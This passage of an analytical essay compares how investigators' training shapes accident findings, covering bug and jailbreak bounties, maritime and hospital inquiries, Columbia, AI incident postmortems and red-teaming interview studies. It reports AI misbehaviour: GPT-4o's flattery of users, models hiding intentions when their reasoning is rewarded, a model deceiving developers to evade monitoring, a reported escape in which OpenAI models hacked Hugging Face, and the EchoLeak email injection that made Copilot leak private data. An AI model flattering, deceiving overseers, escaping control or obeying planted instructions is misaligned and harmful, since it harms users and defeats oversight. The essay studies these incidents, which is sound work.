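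Later bounties from AI companies have often had a much narrower aim. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of safeguards on eight questions related to chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got the model to answer all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly everything. Later that year, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks.

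A success rate of about 1% supports the view that some failures take rare skill to provoke. A large open crowd is still useful, because the company doesn't know beforehand which four people will succeed. But in these bounties, as in Gray Swan's contest, the organizers named the failures in advance, while Twitter let entrants choose which harm to look for.

### When AI does some of the searching

By 2026, 82% of the hunters in Bugcrowd's survey were using AI. Some systems now search for bugs largely by themselves. One from the start-up XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking in June 2025, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since.

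When bug hunters share an AI tool, each finds more flaws, but their findings overlap more. Suppose two hunters each independently find 30% of a program's flaws. Together they find 51%, so the second adds 21 percentage points. If both also use an AI tool that always finds the same 40% of flaws, each finds 58% and together they find about 71%, so the second adds only 13 points. The overlap should be smaller if the hunters use different models, though perhaps not by much, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

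The hunter's remaining contribution consists entirely of flaws that the tool misses. A company can run the tool itself before it opens a bounty, and then pay people only for what is left. Under that arrangement, a second person with the same habits as the tool is worth almost nothing, while someone who knows how nurses actually enter a dose could still be worth a good deal. (In the survey, 74% of hunters said that AI had increased the value of hacking, but they could hardly be expected to say the opposite.)

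AI has also made it very easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bounty payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive for bad reports, whether or not AI had written them. He said the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from above 15% to below 5%. At those rates, his volunteers went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real flaw to more than twenty. But a few months before ending the payments, Stenberg had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs in curl.

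The way companies filter reports can make the crowd of bug hunters less varied. The easiest filter is reputation, where companies read reports from known hunters first or invite only those hunters. This shuts out newcomers, including an administrator who happens to find one serious flaw in her life. Asking for a working demonstration is fairer, because a computer can often check whether an attack succeeds, regardless of who sent it. But this works much better for security holes than for harmful AI answers, which an expert may still have to read.

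## Studies of how accident investigators' training shapes the causes they find

Hospitals, railways, airlines and shipping authorities have investigated accidents for decades, and several researchers have compared the causes that people with different training find in the same accident. A company can often check a doubtful bug report by running the attack again, but accident investigators can rarely repeat the accident and have to rely on logs, wreckage and witnesses.

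### Three deaths during dialysis

Svenson, Lekberg and Johansson (1999), in *On perspective, expertise and differences in accident analyses*, studied an accident in which three hospital patients died during dialysis. A court found only the chief nurse guilty. She received a conditional prison sentence, and the hospital removed her from her job. When the researchers later asked experts in engineering and psychology who was responsible, the experts mainly named other people.

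Profession is only one possible reason for the difference. A court has to decide whether a particular person broke the law, and the experts had no such duty. A lawyer asked to prevent further deaths might also have looked for causes beyond the nurse's actions. Svenson and colleagues say that conclusions depend on the purpose of an analysis as well as on the analyst's training.

An investigation's purpose affects professional investigators too. For *Systemic accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed a convenience sample of 42 safety experts from ten countries. The need to hold somebody accountable came up as an influence on the analysis in 45% of the interviews, and the analyst's experience and training in 36%. One interviewee described an analysis done mainly to show whether a prosecution was likely to succeed. Another said that managers who investigate accidents in their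 own part of a company will not look at themselves. A hospital could appoint a mixed team and still learn little about the shortened checking time if the team reports to the manager who shortened it.

Svenson and colleagues also had the dialysis accident analysed with a formal method called Accident Evolution and Barrier Function. Analysts using this method model an accident as an interaction between a technical system and a human one, and look for barriers that could have stopped the sequence of events. In the penicillin case, one step would be the software cutting the oldest pages and another would be the doctor relying on the summary. An automatic allergy warning would have been a barrier between these steps and the patient.

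In these analyses, people with engineering training tended to find relatively more human errors than technical ones, so a team lead can't assume that an engineer will find the technical causes and a psychologist the human ones. Perhaps engineers don't count it as a fault when a machine does what its designers specified, and so they blame the operator.

The shared method also reduced the influence of profession. The analysts' models of how the accident developed depended relatively little on their training, but the number of acceptable solutions they proposed was related to their training, their motivation or both. So a shared method may help people from different professions agree more about what happened, even if they still differ on what to do about it.

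A method costs less than another team member, and consistency is fairer, since a nurse's career shouldn't depend on which investigator the hospital calls when two can reach opposite conclusions about her. *Comparing the identification of recommendations by different accident investigators* (Johnson, Oltedal and Holloway, 2012) studied the differences that can arise when investigators independently apply the same technique, with the aim of making investigations more consistent. But if all investigators apply a method in the same way, they can all overlook the same thing.

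Svenson and colleagues prefer to have experts with different training analyse accidents together, because they think the interaction between human and technical systems can't be understood otherwise. They infer this from differences between analysts. Testing it would require comparing mixed teams with teams whose members have the same training.

### Mariners and researchers

Hyttinen, Mazaheri and Kujala (2014) made a more detailed comparison in *Effects of the Background and Experience on the Experts' Judgments*. Six mariners, with an average of 16 years' nautical experience, and six maritime researchers with no nautical training each read four Finnish reports on ships that had run aground and listed the causes of each accident. Hyttinen and colleagues sorted the answers into 22 categories, and the readers then drew diagrams with arrows to show which causes had led to which others.

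The table gives some of the results. The highest possible count is 24, since six people read four reports.

| Cause | Times mariners cited it | Times researchers cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate communications | 14 | 17 |
| Inadequate route plan | 13 | 4 |
| Wrong steering decision | 10 | 4 |
| Lack of guidelines | 10 | 15 |
| Poor design of automation | 7 | 2 |
| Mistake by the crew | 5 | 10 |
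| Incompetence | 5 | 0 |
| Bad visibility | 4 | 8 |

The two groups' rankings of all 22 categories had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Hyttinen and colleagues concluded that neither group was better.

All six mariners, but none of the researchers, thought that a poor route plan helped cause the grounding of the *EMS Runner*. In another accident, five mariners and no researchers cited a wrong steering decision, and some answers said that the ship had misused its tugs. Hyttinen and colleagues suspect that the reports mentioned such things in the narrative without analysing them as causes, so only a reader who knew how to handle a ship would see their importance. Domain knowledge likewise helps a pharmacist notice a wrong dose in a fluent summary.

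People can also overlook a cause because it is familiar. The researchers often cited darkness as a reason for poor visibility, but no mariner did. Mariners may see darkness as unavoidable and something a ship with radar should be able to handle. A nurse who has worked short-staffed for ten years could similarly leave staffing off her list of causes.

Hyttinen and colleagues also say that the researchers tended to choose organisational and environmental causes more often than the mariners did. Their counts support this only for environmental causes, which researchers cited 21 times and mariners 14. In the five categories the study classes as organisational, mariners made 30 choices and researchers 28. Researchers more often cited missing guidelines and schedule pressure, while mariners more often cited badly designed equipment and lack of training. The study does not show that practitioners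 blame individuals and academics blame organisations.

The counts can also be used to estimate how many causes mixed teams would have named. Two mariners picked at random would have named about 8.5 different causes per accident between them, a mariner and a researcher about 8.3, and two researchers about 7.4. For teams of six, the estimates are 12.5 for all mariners, 12.2 for three of each, and 10.5 for all researchers. By this measure, mixed teams would have named more causes than teams of researchers but slightly fewer than teams of mariners.

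This happens because the mariners differed so much from one another. Some people's diagrams were more like one from the other group than like others from their own, and some diagrams of the same accident shared no causes. Usability specialists who watch the same recordings disagree in a similar way. People who chose the same causes could still connect them differently. For one accident, two researchers concluded that missing guidelines had made the wind a hazard, while two others drew the arrow from the wind to the guidelines.

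With six people in each group, none of these figures is precise. Hyttinen and colleagues say they would have needed at least ten per group for statistical tests, and warn that some differences may be due to chance. One mariner, for example, made four of the five mentions of incompetence. The groups also differed in years of experience, which Chan and Li note in *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* is known to influence attitudes to safety. The mariners' experience varied by 17 years and the researchers' by five, which may be why the mariners' answers varied more.

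The official investigators had already interviewed the captains and chosen which records to collect, so the study's participants could hardly list a cause those investigators had never looked into. Professional background may matter more at that earlier stage, when an investigator decides whom to talk to.

### Where an investigation stops

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) lists three points at which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen said investigators stop: when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar abnormal event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix.

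Training affects at least the last two. In the penicillin case, a software engineer would see the cut pages as a familiar fault with a known remedy. A nurse may not know why software would cut pages, but knows how a doctor with forty patients reads a summary. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel sums up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". Reiman and Rollenhagen add that even a major accident may not correct a mistaken theory of safety, because people can explain the accident to fit what they already believed.

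A researcher told Underwood and Waterson that he or she would probably use a very different model of accidents after training with other people. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* surveyed 108 Swedish investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services, and found that they differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. If such beliefs influence what investigators look for, the causes identified in an investigation depend partly on who conducts it.

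Factors other than training also stop investigators from searching further for causes. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that many stopped at "preventable causes", those with a practical remedy at the time. Most of the factors that distorted investigations resembled the organisational problems behind accidents more than flawed thinking. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, similarly trace blind spots to work pressure and gaps in methods. A sociologist on a team with two weeks to report and no right to interview senior managers will probably stop at about the same causes as the rest of the team.

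Full-time investigators have another way to limit the influence of one person's background. In Underwood and Waterson's interviews, one said that an inspector presents the findings to other inspectors, who challenge the evidence for each conclusion. They should notice a weak argument, but seem less likely to notice a missing cause if they are all former train drivers.

### Broader boards with familiar findings

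Some countries have merged their separate boards for air, rail and sea accidents, partly so that different kinds of investigator can share specialists. Cedergren and Petersen compared three of these merged boards in Scandinavia. They coded every sentence that described a cause in the analysis sections of 35 railway reports from 2008 and 2009, and interviewed two representatives of each board.

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
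|---|---|---|---|
| Average report length, in pages | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Median number of causes per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Causes involving equipment, physical processes or front-line staff | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Causes involving the company and its management | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Causes involving regulators, associations or government | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Within Boards A and B, the transport sectors cooperated and could use a common pool of specialists. Board C had no such pool, and its sectors shared a building but little else. Its investigators thought each sector was too specialised to learn from the others.

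If access to specialists broadened the search, the reports from Boards A and B should have focused more on management and government than Board C's did. They did so only slightly, and Cedergren and Petersen regard the three boards' distributions of causes as much the same. The reports from A and B described far more causes, but they were also much longer. Board A's reports described about 1.7 causes per page, and those from B and C about 1.3. Board B's larger number of causes may therefore just reflect longer reports.

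Cedergren and Petersen recommend more varied expertise. They conclude from their interviews that investigators tend to focus on what they know, and most of the railway investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, for example as train drivers or maintenance staff. None of the boards had a specialist in regulation or government, and none routinely used experts in psychology or human factors, so they may never have had the kind of diversity that would change a report. But evidence near the tracks is also easier to collect than evidence from a ministry, so even a board of political scientists might report many technical causes.

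Three bodies investigated a 2010 death in a Swedish hospital, which allows a closer comparison. Because one intensive care unit was short of beds, doctors had moved a heart patient with a temporary pacemaker to another. The staff there had not set the monitor to detect the pacemaker, which affected its alarms, and a night nurse later found the patient lifeless. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017) analysed the three reports in *One event, three investigations*.

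The hospital's own team consisted of five staff from the departments involved. It took four months and wrote 14 pages. The national accident authority took 33 months and wrote 81 pages. Its team of three included an investigator in behavioural science, and it consulted five specialists, two in behavioural science, two in medicine and one in medical technology. (The healthcare regulator mainly reviewed the hospital's investigation and named no causes of its own.)

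The hospital and the accident authority each identified four causes, and three were nearly the same: a poor handover, unclear rules for patients moved between units, and problems with how staff used the monitoring system. The hospital's fourth cause was a shortage of nurses on the night shift, and the authority's was the difficulty staff had keeping watch over the patient. Both placed every cause in the roughly six hours between the transfer and the death, and neither asked why Swedish hospitals kept running out of intensive care beds.

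This result suggests that a behavioural scientist does not automatically widen an investigation, but it is only one case, and the investigations weren't independent. Wrigstad and colleagues point out that a hospital's report is always a main source for the authorities that investigate after it, so a narrow focus in that report can carry over into theirs. They also judge the reports by their own theory, which favours causes in the wider system. They may be right that an inquiry into bed shortages would have taught more, but they offer no evidence that it would have saved more patients than a proper handover checklist and better training on the monitor.

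A team can also fail to use the facts it has. In *Comparison of simulated accident investigations performed by groups comprised of homogenous "type"*, Woodcock (2005) had groups whose members shared a personality type investigate a simulated accident. Most groups retrieved about half of the facts, whether or not they were relevant to the cause, and then cited few of them in their conclusions, which were mostly inferences about "root causes". The groups differed more clearly in the character of their answers than in the numbers. Woodcock concludes that a randomly assembled group isn't guaranteed to have varied perspectives, and that people of every type need help to extract more information. Mixing personalities would therefore not remove the need for better interviewing.

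### The Columbia inquiry

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing, and hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, tested this explanation by having engineers fire a similar piece of foam at a wing panel. The foam knocked a large hole in the panel.

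The test couldn't explain why NASA had kept flying even though foam had come off on earlier flights, or why engineers who wanted pictures of the wing during the mission didn't get them. Here the board drew on the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Her 1996 book about the 1986 shuttle accident, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, argued that engineers and managers gradually came to accept damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets as normal. Each step looked reasonable given the one before, and nobody had to break a rule. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

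After hearing her testimony, the board brought her in to help write a chapter of its report comparing the two disasters. One of the board's members, John Logsdon, was an expert in the history and politics of space policy. The report treated NASA's culture as no less important than the foam. It also discussed the end of the Cold War, in a passage that Wrigstad and colleagues quote as a model. The board wrote that NASA had lost the political rivalry that justified its budget but "continued to push an ambitious agenda" without the money for it.

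The Columbia investigation is probably the best example of a social scientist influencing a technical investigation. Vaughan recognised a pattern because she had spent years studying an earlier case of it, and few engineers had that knowledge. Her contribution depended on specialist depth as well as diversity, so a sociologist who had spent those years on an unrelated subject would have added much less.

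It is hard to say what the *Columbia* board would have written without Vaughan. The presidential commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident in 1986 also criticised NASA's decision-making, and it had no sociologist. Vaughan explained the failure differently, with different implications for reform. NASA can replace managers who made a bad decision under pressure, but if competent people following normal procedure had come to see damage as acceptable, their replacements will probably do the same. However, a board that invites a sociologist has already decided to look at the organisation, so Gehman's broad view of the task may explain some of the board's findings.

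The later safety record can't settle the matter either. The shuttle flew 22 more missions before it retired in 2011, and no crew died. Before that, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been:

(111 / 113)^22 ≈ 0.67

NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of the same clean record even if the inquiry had changed nothing. Even a much longer record would not separate the effects of the organisational and technical findings, because NASA also altered the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit.

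### Judging an explanation without a known answer

There is decent evidence that investigators from different professions find different causes, although people in the same profession differ almost as much. Most arguments for mixed investigation teams conclude from this that such teams will explain accidents better, but that doesn't follow, because some of the extra causes they find may be wrong.

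Suppose an accident has ten real contributing factors. Each investigator has a 50% chance of noticing each one, and also proposes two mistaken factors that nobody else thinks of. On average, one investigator's list has five real factors and two mistaken ones, so 71% of it is right. If six investigators pool their lists, the combined list has on average 9.8 of the ten real factors but also 12 mistaken ones, so only 45% of it is right.

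Investigators can't rerun the accident to remove the mistakes, and a majority vote would also remove the real factors that only a mariner or a pharmacist can see. But if members of a uniform team share a mistaken belief, several of them will propose the same wrong cause, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The close match between the two Swedish hospital reports is therefore weak evidence that either was right.

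Investigators can still test parts of an explanation, which is easier with software than with a shipwreck. In the penicillin case, a team could restore the cut pages and run the summary tool a hundred times. If the allergy nearly always appears in the summary, the missing pages clearly mattered. The hospital could test the effect of the shortened checking time by planting omissions in summaries of invented patients and comparing how many omissions doctors catch in one minute and in two. This second test takes more effort and leaves out the stress of a real shift, but it is better than a vote among investigators.

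Comparing accidents with routine operations also helps. The mariners may be right that a poor route plan helped to ground the *EMS Runner*, or they may be able to find fault with almost any route plan. To test this, they could review plans from voyages that ended safely, without being told the outcomes. If they criticise those plans just as often, their criticism of the *EMS Runner*'s plan is less informative. The same applies to an engineer who blames a prompt, or an ethicist who blames a company's values, if they would have done so for any system.

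Researchers could compare teams directly by simulating accidents with known causes. For example, they could alter a chatbot's settings and an office's procedures, simulate the resulting failure, and score mixed and uniform teams on the real causes they find and the false ones they propose. These accidents would contain only causes that their designers had thought of, which is a serious limitation when the teams are supposed to think of new ones.

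Investigations aim to prevent recurrence, but recurrence is hard to use as a test of their findings. Serious accidents are usually too rare, as the shuttle figures illustrate, and so much else changes between them. *Exploring the Influencing Factors of Safety Recommendations' Effectiveness in Indonesian General Aviation* (Basaria, 2023) reports that the number of incidents in the country's general aviation, where small aircraft serve remote mountain airfields, has not fallen despite numerous safety recommendations from accident reports. The investigators may have found the wrong causes, operators may have ignored sound advice, or traffic may have grown, and a count of incidents is not enough to determine which.

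### From causes to repairs

The dialysis study suggests that investigators' backgrounds may affect the fixes they propose more than the causes they find. A hospital that can afford only a few hours of outside expertise might therefore bring in outsiders when the team drafts its recommendations. The Swedish survey found that this phase was comparatively brief and generally not well supported.

Counting solutions doesn't measure their quality. Hospital safety specialists often rank repairs by how little they rely on people's memory and attention. By that standard, changing the software so that it can't drop an allergy is a stronger repair than emailing doctors a reminder to check the original record. A team of managers may favour the email because they can send it that afternoon. An engineer on the team would know whether the software change is feasible, and a nurse might point out that staff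 would soon click past an alarm that appeared for every allergy.

Hospitals could test whether mixed teams propose stronger repairs by reviewing their old investigations. They would note who took part in each one and have someone who doesn't know the team's makeup rate each recommendation. The comparison could mislead, because a shocking death may lead a hospital both to appoint a broader team and to spend more on repairs. Randomly assigning incidents of similar severity to mixed and uniform teams would avoid this problem.

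Law and rank also limit what a team can recommend. In the Swedish case, the hospital's investigators proposed changes to working procedures and staff behaviour. The accident authority could address recommendations only to regulators, so it asked the regulator to ensure that the hospital had and followed a safety management system. Svenson and colleagues make a similar point about the dialysis court, whose verdict fell on someone too low in the hierarchy to change how the hospital worked. A nurse on an investigation team may know exactly which routine is dangerous, but it will stay in place unless the report reaches someone with the authority to change it.

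## AI incident inquiries and interviews with practitioners

When an AI system fails, the company that built it usually runs the inquiry, because the company holds most of the evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an outside investigator would need from that company. Its framework covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and email accounts. The framework treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, as aviation investigators' methods do, and sorts the causes into three groups.

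System factors are choices the developers made, such as the training data, the training method, the standing instructions (the "system prompt") and the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular task. Examples are an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes closest to the harm, when the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan badly. (Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an agent thinks like a person.)

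They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data without the user doing anything. The filters that should have caught the instructions were a system factor, and the attacker's text in the inbox was a contextual one. The cognitive error is unclear. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or it may have distinguished the two and followed the hidden text anyway. Outsiders would need the logs and the model's written reasoning to tell which.

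The first two columns of the table summarize the framework. The third column is an inference from what someone would need to understand to read the records.

| Cause | Main records needed | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training documentation, change logs, system prompts, logs from the connecting code | Machine-learning and software engineers |
| Contextual factors | User's request, pages and emails the agent read, tool permissions and errors | Security specialists for planted instructions, and people who know the work for unclear requests or bad sources |
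| Cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions | People who know what a competent professional would have done, with a machine-learning researcher |

The researcher belongs in the last row because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. A pharmacist might read a sensible paragraph about a patient's allergy and wrongly conclude that the allergy had affected the model's answer.

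The timing of an inquiry can matter as much as the expertise of its investigators. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to store nothing. If a hospital takes six weeks to assemble an ideal panel, there may be no logs to review.

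### No equivalent of a crash board

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules and databases for AI incidents and found gaps at every stage. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen otherwise. California's law also covers some events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. No widely adopted system collects near misses, although more established high-risk industries routinely do.

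Companies can't rely on software to notice every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reporting forms vary in how much detail they collect about causes. The European Commission's form has a field for the likely cause, and the definitive cause goes in a final report, while the OECD's form has detailed categories from the start, including human error and overreliance on the system.

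The review describes companies that must report incidents, authorities that receive the reports, and databases that often depend on news stories. It describes no body that sends its own investigators to AI incidents in general, as transport boards do for crashes. Transport boards do investigate AI when it is driving a vehicle. After an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated and criticised the company's safety culture as well as the operator. Regulators such as the EU's AI Office can demand documents from AI companies, but their job is to enforce the law, and the dialysis court showed how much a legal purpose can narrow an explanation.

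For most AI incidents, the public depends on what the company decides to publish. Ezell and colleagues note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis.

### The flattering model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

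OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an "early assessment" of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

OpenAI employees publicly stressed different causes. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, while Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company hadn't built enough nuance into its use of feedback. These explanations may each be partly right, but outsiders have no way to weigh them.

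Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the model to a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. Its own experts also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. Managers had to choose between the good results and the experts' unease, and they decided to launch.

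The testers had partly recognised the failure, but OpenAI didn't act on it. The company describes them as experienced model designers who knew its rules for model behaviour thoroughly. A clinical psychologist might have turned "slightly off" into "it agrees with a paranoid user", which would have been much harder to override with user ratings. But staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the model. The company still had no test for sycophancy and no rule for what to do when testers and metrics disagreed.

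OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such qualitative warnings, even when the metrics look good. Although this sounds right after a failure, the warnings are a weak signal if testers are uneasy about every second launch. The review doesn't include the number of earlier updates that also felt slightly off to someone but turned out fine.

### Three faults at once

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's report, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), attributes the decline to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second, a configuration error on Google's TPU chips, could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The third was a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code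 for those chips, and it could disrupt the model's selection of its next word.

The faults overlapped and affected different users. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The compiler bug was particularly hard to trace because, as Anthropic explained, its behaviour changed with unrelated factors. Anthropic's engineers eventually isolated a test case and shared it with the compiler team. On 12 September, Anthropic first reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

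Finding that compiler bug took people who understood how a chip handles numbers, and then help from others who knew the compiler better. A doctor, lawyer or sociologist would not have found it. A team of only model-training experts might have failed too, because tracing requests between servers and debugging a compiler take different skills. The incident strongly supports using specialists, and using several kinds of them.

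Users noticed the failure first and were better at detecting it than the engineers, though only the engineers could explain it. In his post *Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they depended on users to send examples.

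OpenAI's inquiry suggests that companies should listen more carefully to people who judge by experience, and Anthropic's suggests that they should have enough engineers with rare skills. These lessons are compatible because they concern different tasks. But both companies wrote their own accounts, and engineers who investigate an incident are more likely to stop at an engineering fault. For instance, Anthropic could have written more about why it decided to run its models on three kinds of hardware, or how many complaints it took before somebody opened an investigation.

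### Who investigated in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that reached different users on different schedules. Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) quotes the company on one of them. Engineers meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every turn after that, so Claude seemed forgetful even though the models themselves were sound.

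Again, users had complained for weeks before the company published an explanation, and Fortune (2026) reported that the slow response was testing their loyalty. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations, but these may not have helped much with a fault in the surrounding product. People who use the tool all day for work, whatever their profession, would probably notice such a fault before a benchmark revealed it.

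In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some training runs had accidentally used models' written reasoning when rewarding them, against its own policy. A model trained this way may learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them, as an experiment cited by Ezell and colleagues has shown. According to *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a community news post, the company asked Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR to review both the problem and its own analysis. All three do technical research on AI safety, so they added independence from OpenAI much more than a new discipline. Independence is probably the right priority for a question about reward code.

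It is less clear who explained a more alarming incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and announced protocols to keep control of models during training. In mid-August, some of its largest planned training runs were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

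The company had launched a model the year before despite its testers' unease about the model's tone, but now it was holding back major training runs. An escape is harder to dispute than a tester's impression of tone. But the new protocols don't show who worked out how the models escaped, or whether anyone on the inquiry favoured another explanation.

### Exploration or classification

Company inquiries rarely describe the people doing the work, so interviews are useful even when the samples are small. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts meant to provoke failures. Fifteen of the participants were PhD students. The team found 107 candidates through public datasets and papers, and invited 76. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered the participant's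 own published work. Two researchers then coded the transcripts for themes.

Twenty of them treated red-teaming as exploration. The possible prompts are endless, so the goal is to search them efficiently, as judged by a high attack success rate, wide coverage and varied prompts. The other two treated it as classification, deciding beforehand what counted as a failure, such as hate speech or a chatbot contradicting itself, and scoring the results against those labels.

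Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training, with exploration coming from reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward) and classification from language processing. The numbers give this little support. Fourteen participants described expertise in language models or language processing, and twelve of those fourteen chose exploration. Both people who chose classification belonged to this group, but if background made no difference at all, that would still happen about 39% of the time:

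(14 × 13) / (22 × 21) ≈ 0.39

All 22 participants also had a background in computer science, so the study compares related specialities within one discipline. A lawyer or a nurse might frame the task in a way that none of the participants did.

A tester who works from fixed labels can measure known failures consistently but is unlikely to discover a new kind. Testers who explore without fixed labels can stumble on one, if somebody recognises it. In practice, many explorers borrowed labels anyway, because ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and usually kept their definitions of harm. One said that a popular dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly reworded the same few. Separate teams that start from the same dataset will share its gaps, however different their members are.

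Participants also made judgements outside their field. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because the labels didn't match his own understanding of copyright, which a lawyer could have checked. Another, living abroad, couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A third said that only professionals could judge whether instructions for poison gas were accurate. None of the 22 participants reported working with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming, although a few had done so on other projects.

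### Pressure to let the defenders win

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, asked what happens to findings after testers report them. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. Only two participants were women.

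Eleven described testing that began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding means delay. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win. Another had attacked weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors that fed its AI. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw because it lay in the basic design, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. (The managers had earlier liked the fake disaster reports that the testers generated, and thought of using them to promote the product.)

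Low rank made it even harder for red teams to be heard. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Adding a pharmacist or an anthropologist to such a team would help it notice a wider range of problems, but wouldn't make others listen to it. A less varied team might prevent more harm if it reported to someone who could postpone a launch.

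Outside experts didn't always get to use their expertise. A specialist in risk and crisis management received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them, which required almost no knowledge of crises. In another project, psychologists advised on a therapy assistant. Their questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, so the company shortened the questionnaires. The psychologists understood therapy, but the team could learn only from users how distressed people react to therapy from a machine.

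Familiarity with a system can also narrow the search for flaws. One participant said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to base their attacks on that knowledge and become less creative. Investigators may need such familiarity, however, since only people who knew the system in detail could have explained Anthropic's compiler bug.

Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are still easier to make. That seems sensible, and it would probably help the weather software more than a new recruit would. Their study can't show how often companies ignore findings, though. Most participants were testers recalling their own treatment, referrals tend to reach people with similar experiences, and nobody counted how many reported flaws the developers fixed. Some constraints, such as the government's list of sensitive terms, may also be particular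 to China.

### When AI analysts agree

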